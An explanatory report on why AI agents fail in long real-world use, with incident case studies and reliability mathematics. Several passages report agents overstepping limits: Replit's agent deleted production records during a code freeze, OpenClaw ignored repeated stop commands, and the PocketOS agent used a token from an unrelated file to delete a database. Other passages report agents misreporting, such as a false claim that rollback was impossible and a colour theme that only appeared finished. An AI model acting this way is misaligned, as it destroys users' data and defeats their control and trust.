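# The gap between AI agent demonstrations and reliable performance: interrupted tasks, unstable memory and destructive actions

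## What AI agents are and what a demonstration shows

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool such as a web browser, and reads the result before choosing the next one. A chatbot can help a user word an email, but according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply by itself.

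The public has mostly encountered AI agents through demonstrations, such as a launch video or a single ambitious project that succeeded. Agents improved quickly through 2025 and 2026, but people who left them to work for hours on real accounts and code have often had worse results than the demonstrations led them to expect. The evidence on how wide that gap is, what causes it and how far newer systems have closed it varies greatly in quality.

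### The agent loop

Most agents share one basic design. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, traces it to ReAct, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and observes the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a working version, used in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the invoices and newsletters in an inbox into separate folders, and to delete nothing until the user confirms. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop. The harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools (list messages, open a message, move it, delete it) and the user's request. The model has no access to the mailbox and can only return text. Here it returns a tool call,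 which is a request in a fixed format, to list the fifty newest messages. The harness carries out the call, adds the senders and subject lines to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

One subject line is just "March", so the model's next tool call opens that message. The harness fetches the text, which is an invoice. The model then calls a tool to move the message to the invoices folder, the harness moves it and adds a line confirming the move, and so on down the list. The run, the agent's whole attempt at the task, ends when the model returns an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool call.

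Bolin describes the final message as the signal that the loop has terminated, and it may be a report of finished work or a question for the user. The basic loop doesn't check that the inbox is sorted, so the run ends even if the model writes "All done" after sorting only thirty of fifty messages.

### Context, memory and permissions

Every tool result makes the prompt longer, and Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The limit is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) and covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Fifty subject lines fit easily, but twenty thousand messages with their reply chains may not. In the studies that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed, performance often collapsed well before the window was full.

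The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the history with a shorter version. In early versions of Codex, the user had to type a command, and the model then wrote a summary that became the new starting point. By January 2026, according to Bolin, Codex compacted automatically once the history passed a set length, and the replacement included an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers could decode. In the inbox example, a thousand subject lines might shrink to a note that the agent has filed 340 invoices so far. The user's rule about deletion is a standing instruction, meaning that it applies for the rest of the work, but it is stored in the same history. If the shorter version omits the rule, the model continues without it. If the replacement is encrypted, the user can't read it to check whether the rule is still there.

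Unlike compaction, which works within a run, persistent memory carries information between sessions. The harness saves notes, files or database entries and feeds them back to the model later. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents for office teams that have such a memory alongside their own files and tools. A user could tell such an agent once that mail from the accountant must stay in the inbox, and the rule would still apply a month later if the harness had saved the note correctly and retrieved it at the right moment. If a note is stale or garbled, the model has little to distinguish it from a good one.

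Permissions define what an agent may do, either through text instructions alone or through limits enforced by software. Codex's prompt, for example, includes a message listing the folders it may write to and when it should ask the user first. Software limits apply whatever the model writes. One example is a sandbox, a closed-off area in which commands can do little harm. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. In the inbox case, "don't delete anything" is a text instruction. A mail connection that cannot delete messages is a software limit, and it would still apply if compaction removed the instruction.

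### Three ways for a run to fail

Most of the ways an agent can do poor work, such as wording a reply badly, are familiar from chatbots. Interrupted tasks, unstable memory and destructive actions matter more once an agent works alone for a long time.

The first is task interruption, in which the run stops or stalls before meeting its goal, or cannot resume. An agent fails in this way if it files thirty messages and announces that it has finished while others remain, or if it opens the same message over and over. A pause to ask for permission doesn't count if the work resumes once the user answers.

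Unstable memory means that the agent loses or corrupts something it was told, either through compaction during a run or through a bad note from an earlier session. This can be hard to spot because the agent keeps working, and may do so fluently.

A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something of value and is hard or impossible to undo. Emptying a folder of invoices and then the trash is destructive, whereas moving an invoice to the wrong folder is only a nuisance. One type of failure can also cause another, as when an agent loses the instruction not to delete files and then deletes them.

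### From AutoGPT to personal agents

The loop became widely known in the spring of 2023 through AutoGPT, an open-source program that let GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, set itself subtasks to reach a goal the user had typed in. AutoGPT often repeated steps without making progress.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. Its launch video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork without human help. Carl Brown, a software developer, disputed this in a video of his own. According to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the task by hand in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed.

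*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a fuller test, in which a team at the research company Answer.AI tried Devin on 20 tasks from its own work. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. In one case it spent more than a day attempting a setup that the hosting service did not support. In another it got stuck reading web pages and went to sleep. It also produced a colour theme that looked finished, but when a team member tried to change it, they found that the theme did nothing and the colours on screen were the defaults. The team was most bothered that it could find no pattern to predict which tasks would work.

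Twenty tasks from one company is a small, narrow sample, and several of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that Devin handled badly. Still, the low success rate was predictable from Cognition's own launch report, which said that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. Devin succeeded at three of the 20 tasks, or 15%. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench, so the near match is partly luck, but the benchmark figure was a far better guide to that month's results than the video was.

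Cognition's *Devin annual performance review 2025* reports that the rate at which developers accept Devin's code changes doubled in a year. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) announced an agent with its own computer that could plan a meal and buy the ingredients. OpenAI has since marked the post as outdated. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their mail and files, spread quickly among enthusiasts. One of them watched it delete messages from an inbox against instructions.

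Programming agents were meanwhile taking on larger projects. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, surveys ten such efforts. In January 2026, hundreds of agents running on GPT-5.2 worked for a week without interruption and wrote a web browser of more than a million lines. It could display simple sites but was far from ready for real users. In February, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had the company's Claude model build a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler was able to compile the Linux kernel. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had spent nearly 80 hours stuck at one point in a Pokémon game.

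Personal agents reached the mass market that autumn. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada within a month and a half. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user has left. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). These products can access data that people would hate to lose, such as the emails, logins and calendar events that Parvez (2026) lists in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

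Both companies built in checks. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Muse proceeds once the user has authorised a job. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that a separate agent called Sentinel watches for online actions the user has not approved.

The agents are much better at everyday chores than those of even a year earlier. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced *LifeVal*, a benchmark for such work, with tasks ranging from finding childcare to government paperwork. A Korean summary of the results, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), reports average scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots at their launch, over 169 tasks attempted several times each. It adds that OpenAI has not published the full task list or the grading method, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the scores.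 If the scores are accurate, the newer model usually does well but still falls short often enough for a regular user to notice.

### What a demonstration can show

A demonstration shows that something is possible, and Kapoor and colleagues run one-off trials because this is worth knowing. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. The agent lost track of where the right credentials were and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Kapoor and colleagues take the result as an early warning that app stores may soon face a flood of automated submissions, and one success is enough to support that warning. They also acknowledge that such a trial has a sample size of one and measures the best case. A demonstration is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed in ordinary use, for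 several reasons.

Whoever stages a demonstration chooses the task, and may also choose which attempt to show. If an agent succeeds 15% of the time, as Devin did at Answer.AI, ten recorded attempts have about an 80% chance of including at least one success. Viewers can't tell from the video how many attempts there were.

Demonstrations also take place under easy conditions. A demonstration inbox holds perhaps forty tidy messages, so the context window never fills and compaction never happens. A new account has no old notes to go out of date. A short run may therefore never use the mechanisms most likely to cause trouble in a long one. Somebody is usually watching, ready to answer a question or stop the agent if it goes wrong. If the agent deletes the wrong thing from a test account, nobody loses anything and the presenter can start again.

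Even the system subscribers use can differ from the one demonstrated. OpenAI presented Dots running on GPT-6 Astra in September, but Forlini reports that by November it was sending some tasks to models that need less computing power. OpenAI says its newest models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. That may well be right, but the September demonstration is no evidence for it.

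Ten successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, even if the company demonstrates ordinary tasks, hides no takes and gives the agent no help. If an agent fails on a share *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* flawless runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten runs, the bound is about 26%. An agent that fails one job in four would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time.

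| Flawless runs in a row | Failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 2 | up to 78% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

Beyond the first few rows, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Devin's first two tasks at Answer.AI are an example of the second row. Both succeeded, and Husain, Flath and Whitaker describe one of them as a glimpse into the future. Two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Over the month, the team counted 70% of its tasks as failures.

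The bound also covers only jobs like the ones in the trial. Three hundred clean runs on small test inboxes are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a large and messy one, and a single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Long tasks are too expensive to repeat that many times. The iPhone app cost Kapoor and colleagues about $1,000, most of it spent on checking the app's status, and Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000. Three hundred runs would cost about $300,000 for the first and $6 million for the second, so nobody has a failure rate for the longest and most impressive projects.

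If an agent fails at 1% of its jobs, an audience watching one run at a launch has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If one in ten of Muse's first 10 million account holders gave it a single job a day, the same failure rate would mean 10,000 failed jobs daily.

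## Reported cases of agents destroying data

Most of what the public knows about serious agent failures comes from reports of individual cases. Between July 2025 and November 2026, several people described losing data to an agent, usually in a social media post. News sites repeated the stories and sometimes changed the details. In October 2026 they spread a story that seems not to have involved an agent at all. In three cases, the user or company involved gave enough detail to follow events step by step.

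### Replit and the code freeze (July 2025)

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where users describe an app in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. Fortune reported on 23 July 2025 that Lemkin's project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing should change in the production system, the live system that real users depend on. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

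Despite the freeze, the agent ran commands on the live database that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work in this case, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. The separation matters most because it applies even if the agent ignores the user's instructions.

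Masad's admission makes this one of the better-supported cases, since Replit had good reason to deny the story if it could. How much the agent deleted is less certain. Lemkin later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, and found it was wrong. Fortune does not name the language model behind Replit's agent.

### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox (February 2026)

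Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), had been using the open-source personal agent OpenClaw on a small "toy inbox". It worked well there, so she then used it on her real inbox. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2026)), Yue says she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to".

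OpenClaw was running on a Mac mini and could search and delete mail through a command-line tool. Yue was following along on her phone. Her screenshot shows the agent issuing commands to clear the inbox, one with a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" unless it was on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", told it to stop, and then typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini to end the program.

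Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the shortened history no longer contained her instruction. This explanation fits how compaction works, and researchers have since recreated the situation in an experiment. But it is her own diagnosis, and the posts include neither the shortened history nor a log that would confirm it. It also doesn't explain why the agent continued after 6:01, when she had already given it a new instruction. A message typed into a chat may not take effect until the agent has finished what it is doing.

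Accounts of the damage conflict. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), based on a single Business Insider article, says the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a monitor of AI incident news, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary. The posts that Willison quotes describe deletion under way but give no number, so "attempted" is probably too weak and "hundreds" is plausible but unconfirmed. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue could have restored them if the commands moved them there, as their notes described. Neither database mentions a change to OpenClaw in response.

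Yue had tested the agent on a test inbox of less important mail before trusting it with her real one. But the test inbox, like one in a demonstration, was too small to trigger compaction.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion (April 2026)

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The company was running the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane stressed the choice of model because people often blame such accidents on cheap or outdated models.

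On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company. The agent searched for a way into Railway and, in a file unrelated to its task, found an API token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account. It used the token to send Railway a one-line deletion request. The volume turned out to hold the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

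The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were.

#### Which credential the agent used

Crane says the token was made for adding and removing web domains. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab says it had access to everything in the customer's account. Both can be true, since a token made for one purpose can have broader permissions.

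Crane and Railway mainly disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment within a project, but admitted that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Railway was right that narrower tokens existed, but their limits mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing domains in production might therefore still have been able to delete production data, so Crane's complaint that he couldn't get a token for domains alone has some merit.

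#### Whether the data came back

Railway very probably recovered the deleted data. When Crane wrote about the deletion roughly 30 hours afterwards, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway restored the data that weekend, in about an hour. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again "with all their data". Railway also confirmed the recovery in an email to Live Science, cited in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

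Other accounts do not report that the data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions "significant data loss" and no recovery. Both match what Crane knew when he posted. The OECD summary, again written by AI, also reports a 30-hour outage, which looks like a misreading. Crane had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

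The statements about full recovery come from Railway, which had an interest in making them. But the data belonged to a customer who was publicly furious with Railway and could easily have contradicted a false claim.

Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion request removed the backups' entries along with the volume, so the backups looked unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway separately kept disaster backups for every customer at another site. Crane was right that he could no longer access his backups, but the volume had not held the only copies.

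#### What Railway and Cursor did

Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours so that users could undo a mistake, but deletion requests sent directly from software, as the agent's was, took effect at once. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make it clearer what each token allows.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. He writes that an agent cannot "go rogue" through it. That claim is too strong, because an agent that finds an old token on disk can bypass the safer connection, as this one did. The 48-hour delay is the better protection because it covers both routes, but it wouldn't help if an agent logged in to the database directly and emptied the tables.

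Cursor's share of the blame is harder to judge. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, responds that the documentation is explicit about the guardrails' limits. When an agent uses another company's tools, Cursor asks the user to approve each action, unless the user has put those tools on a list of exceptions. But the agent sent its request with curl, a general-purpose command for contacting web services, rather than through Railway's tools for agents. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS required approval for such commands, so readers can't tell whether a safeguard failed or the team had switched it off.

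Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. According to Crane, a Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to prevent this. If so, restrictions built into the software can fail as well, though engineers can find and fix such a bug.

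### Other reports from 2026

#### The DataTalks.Club course platform

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data courses, gave a detailed account of his accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

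Grigorev had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the short list of duplicates with the full list of the real platform's resources. It then proposed deleting everything through Terraform because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev read the proposal, found it logical and let Claude go ahead. The command destroyed the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

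The deletion also removed the backups that Grigorev could see. AWS staff found one he couldn't see and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, tests every night that one of them can be restored, and runs Terraform commands himself. He says the incident was his own fault, and repeats this in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, where he also argues that limiting what an agent can access works better than trying to block every dangerous command.

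A missing file first led to harmless duplicates. The production system was in danger only after the file was back in place and the agent ran a command that deleted everything listed in it. A short account in Fortune (2026) covers only the first half of the accident, blaming a setup mistake on a new laptop for confusing the automation about what was safe to delete.

#### 48,000 files and a Windows junction

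In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains how this happened. As part of repairing software that analysed historical stock-options data, the agent had to rebuild a test environment. The test folder contained Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to a location elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated them as real folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also irreparably damaged the project's Git repository, which held all earlier versions, and there was no remote copy.

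According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the developer had told the agent to modify only the copy and leave the original alone. If so, the agent may have been following the instruction as well as it understood the disk's layout. It apologised afterwards, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) takes its headline from the agent's words. These articles count as a single source because they all rely on one Reddit post, which its author had deleted by the time TechRadar published *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. Nobody has confirmed the event, though the mechanism is believable because careless deletion scripts can make the same mistake.

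#### William Baude's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps copies of users' files online, and shared the story as a public service announcement. Cross dates the deletion to 4 November 2026 and notes that the version of Claude and how it accessed Baude's files are not public. Without those details, it is unclear whether the agent misunderstood the request or a file tool malfunctioned.

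#### The television series

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a Swedish summary, notes that the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about an AI. English-language coverage appeared the next day, including *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026).

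Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported on 19 October that TV4 had investigated the loss of the series' edit and concluded that a person had deleted it by mistake, with no AI involved, and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could re-edit the season for 2027. Four days earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* had included TV4's denial under a headline that blamed an agent. Human error is the better-supported explanation, because TV4's programme director spoke on the record and the original sources did not.

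### What the cases have in common

In each of the six cases that did involve an agent, the agent had more access than its task required. An agent working in a test environment doesn't need a token for the whole account, and one renumbering old notes doesn't need permission to delete this year's syllabus. Yue wanted suggestions about her mail, which an agent can make without permission to delete it.

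In four of the accidents, the agent also moved from a test system to a live one, and nothing blocked it. Replit's agent was working in development, and the PocketOS agent in staging. Claude was supposed to delete duplicates in one case and rebuild a test folder in another.

The names and lists that an agent sees can also mislead it about what they refer to. A junction looks like a folder, and Terraform's state file has the same format whether it lists twenty duplicates or a business's entire infrastructure. A person can make the same mistake but might notice that deleting the files by hand was taking too long, whereas the agent in the September case deleted about 470 files a second.

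Backups helped only if the deletion didn't reach them. Crane's were deleted with the volume, Grigorev's visible backups were deleted with the database, and the September developer's version history was on the same disk as the files. Most of the surviving copies were ones the agent couldn't reach, and in two cases the user didn't know they existed.

| Case | A limit that could have prevented or delayed the loss | Where the data came back from |
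|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate development and production databases | Lemkin's manual recovery |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Mail access without permission to delete | Unknown; possibly the mail trash |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deletion protection on the live database | A backup visible only to AWS |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No production token within the agent's reach, or a delay on deletion | Railway's disaster backups |
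| 48,000 files, September 2026 | A sandbox containing only the test copy | No recovery reported |
| Baude, November 2026 | Access to the old notes only | Dropbox |

All of these limits existed long before AI agents. According to an article on PocketOS by the technology publisher O'Reilly, AI amplifies existing faults in how companies run their systems and isn't the real cause. The cases partly support this. Anyone holding that token could have deleted the volume, and a tired employee could have run the same Terraform command. But ordinary software doesn't respond to a login problem by searching unrelated files for another key. PocketOS's loss required both weak security, which had apparently done no harm before, and an agent that used it in a way nobody had asked for.

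Some toolmakers are now removing dangerous commands. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that version 8 of Prisma, a tool that programmers use to work with databases, has no reset command. Prisma presents this as a structural fix. It does stop agents from deleting data with that command, but an agent with full access to the database could still delete the data in other ways.

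### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and ended with "I violated every principle I was given". Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked and described "a catastrophic failure on my part". Baude's agent told him, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Headlines presented these statements as confessions, and Crane called his agent's reply an admission "on the record, in writing".

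When a user asks an agent why it destroyed data, the model receives the question at the end of the run's history, like any other prompt, and writes a reply that fits. Apart from any working notes that the harness saved, it has no record of the computation that produced the destructive command. Its explanation is therefore less valuable than a confession from a person, who remembers what they were thinking. Another model given the transcript and asked to explain the command would be in much the same position and would probably write a similar apology.

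How an owner phrases the question also affects the agent's reply. Live Science notes that AI systems often tell users what they seem to want to hear, and The Daily WTF jokes that the right prompt will make a model confess to killing President Kennedy. An owner who has just lost a database is likely to ask a question that invites an apology, and Baude's agent began by agreeing that he was right to be angry.

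Such a reply can still be accurate about events in the transcript. The user can check the log to see whether the agent ran the command it describes, and Railway's records did confirm the deletion request. But a log cannot confirm statements about motives, such as the claim that Replit's agent "panicked". The same agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could get his data back.

The PocketOS agent's reply is unreliable even about the rules. The only rule on destructive actions that it quoted was never to run destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git is the software that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally forbid the deletion, though its intent surely covered it. The agent counted the deletion as a violation, arguing that deleting a database was far worse. SecureWorld went further and reported that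 the rules forbade destructive commands in general. Crane adds that the project had rules of its own.

Text that an agent writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence of its reasons than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the outcome can't have influenced it. Claude told Grigorev that Terraform had created the resources and should therefore remove them. That reasoning fits the command that followed, and it contains the mistake, since Terraform's list of resources by then included the real platform. To test such an explanation, an engineer could restore the agent's history to just before the deletion, change one detail, such as the state file, and run the agent many times to see whether it still deletes the resources. None of the accounts describes such a test.

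### What case reports cannot show

These cases show that agents take destructive actions in ordinary use, including when they run on a leading model, as in the well-documented PocketOS case. When Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion, the executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

The reported cases can't show how often agents destroy data. Six cases in sixteen months would be one in 10,000 if agents had done 60,000 comparable jobs, and one in 100 million if they had done 600 million. Nobody has published the number of jobs, and nobody knows how many losses went unreported. Lemkin had an online following and Yue's job made her story newsworthy, whereas someone who loses a folder of holiday photographs may tell only their family. The cases also can't show how much the conditions they share, such as a powerful token left on a developer's machine, raise the risk,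 because many companies probably keep such tokens there without an accident.

The cases also don't show which agents are the most dangerous. Claude was involved in at least four of the six, but it is also one of the most popular models for programming, and more use means more accidents even at the same failure rate. Nor do the cases show whether newer models are safer. Baude's case shows that an agent could still delete the wrong files in November 2026, but without the model's version, readers can't tell whether the latest models do so less often than Opus 4.6 did in April.

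Abdelwahab argues that people, unlike agents, understand that production and staging are different, and that they stop to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going. He may be right, but he offers no figures, and Grigorev's account includes several human mistakes before the agent's. A fair comparison would need the number of destructive mistakes that people and agents make on the same kind of work, with the same access. News reports can't provide those counts because they rarely cover ordinary human mistakes. A person apparently deleted the Swedish television series, and the English-language technology press probably wouldn't have covered it if the deletion hadn't first been reported as an AI's mistake.

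## How small error rates add up over a long task

An agent is more likely to fail at a long job than a short one because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the job needs every step to be right, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, an agent completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 300 steps only 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 99%, 90% and 74%. An audience could hardly tell these two agents apart in a ten-step demonstration, but a user would soon notice the difference on a job with hundreds of tool calls.

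Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that an agent can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with a chance of success *s*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long.

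Some long jobs don't need every step to be right. An agent that files 1,000 messages with 99% accuracy will almost never file them all correctly, but about 990 will still end up in the right place. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. Errors add up when later steps build on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex program, or when one mistake ruins the whole job, as when an agent empties the trash.

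### The half-life model

Real tasks have steps of unequal size, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent may spend much less time on such a task than a skilled person would. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

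Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of task time, however far it has got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it also describes radioactive decay. The 50% horizon, *T*, then works like a half-life, and the chance of success on a task of length *t* is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

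Setting (1/2)^(*t*/*T*) equal to a success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon for that rate, *t* = *T* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). The multiplier on *T* is about 0.32 for 80% and about 0.0145 for 99%. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

Ord checked the 80% figure against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study of March 2025. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord also drew half-life curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves while using one fewer parameter, though he hadn't run a formal statistical comparison.

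### METR's formula

METR models success rate against task length with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale. In a March 2026 note, METR gives the horizon, or task length, at success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is *h*/4 and the 99% horizon is *h*/99.

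The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. In May 2026, METR considered this the longest horizon its tasks could measure reliably. The last column uses β = 0.6, roughly the value implied by METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%).

| Required success rate | Half-life model | METR's formula, β = 1 | METR's formula, β = 0.6 |
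|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 4 h | 1 h 35 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 47 min | 25 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 10 min | 27 s |

All three columns describe an agent that completes half of its two-day tasks. If the user needs 99% reliability, the longest suitable job could be anywhere from less than half a minute to 14 minutes.

### Catching and repairing mistakes

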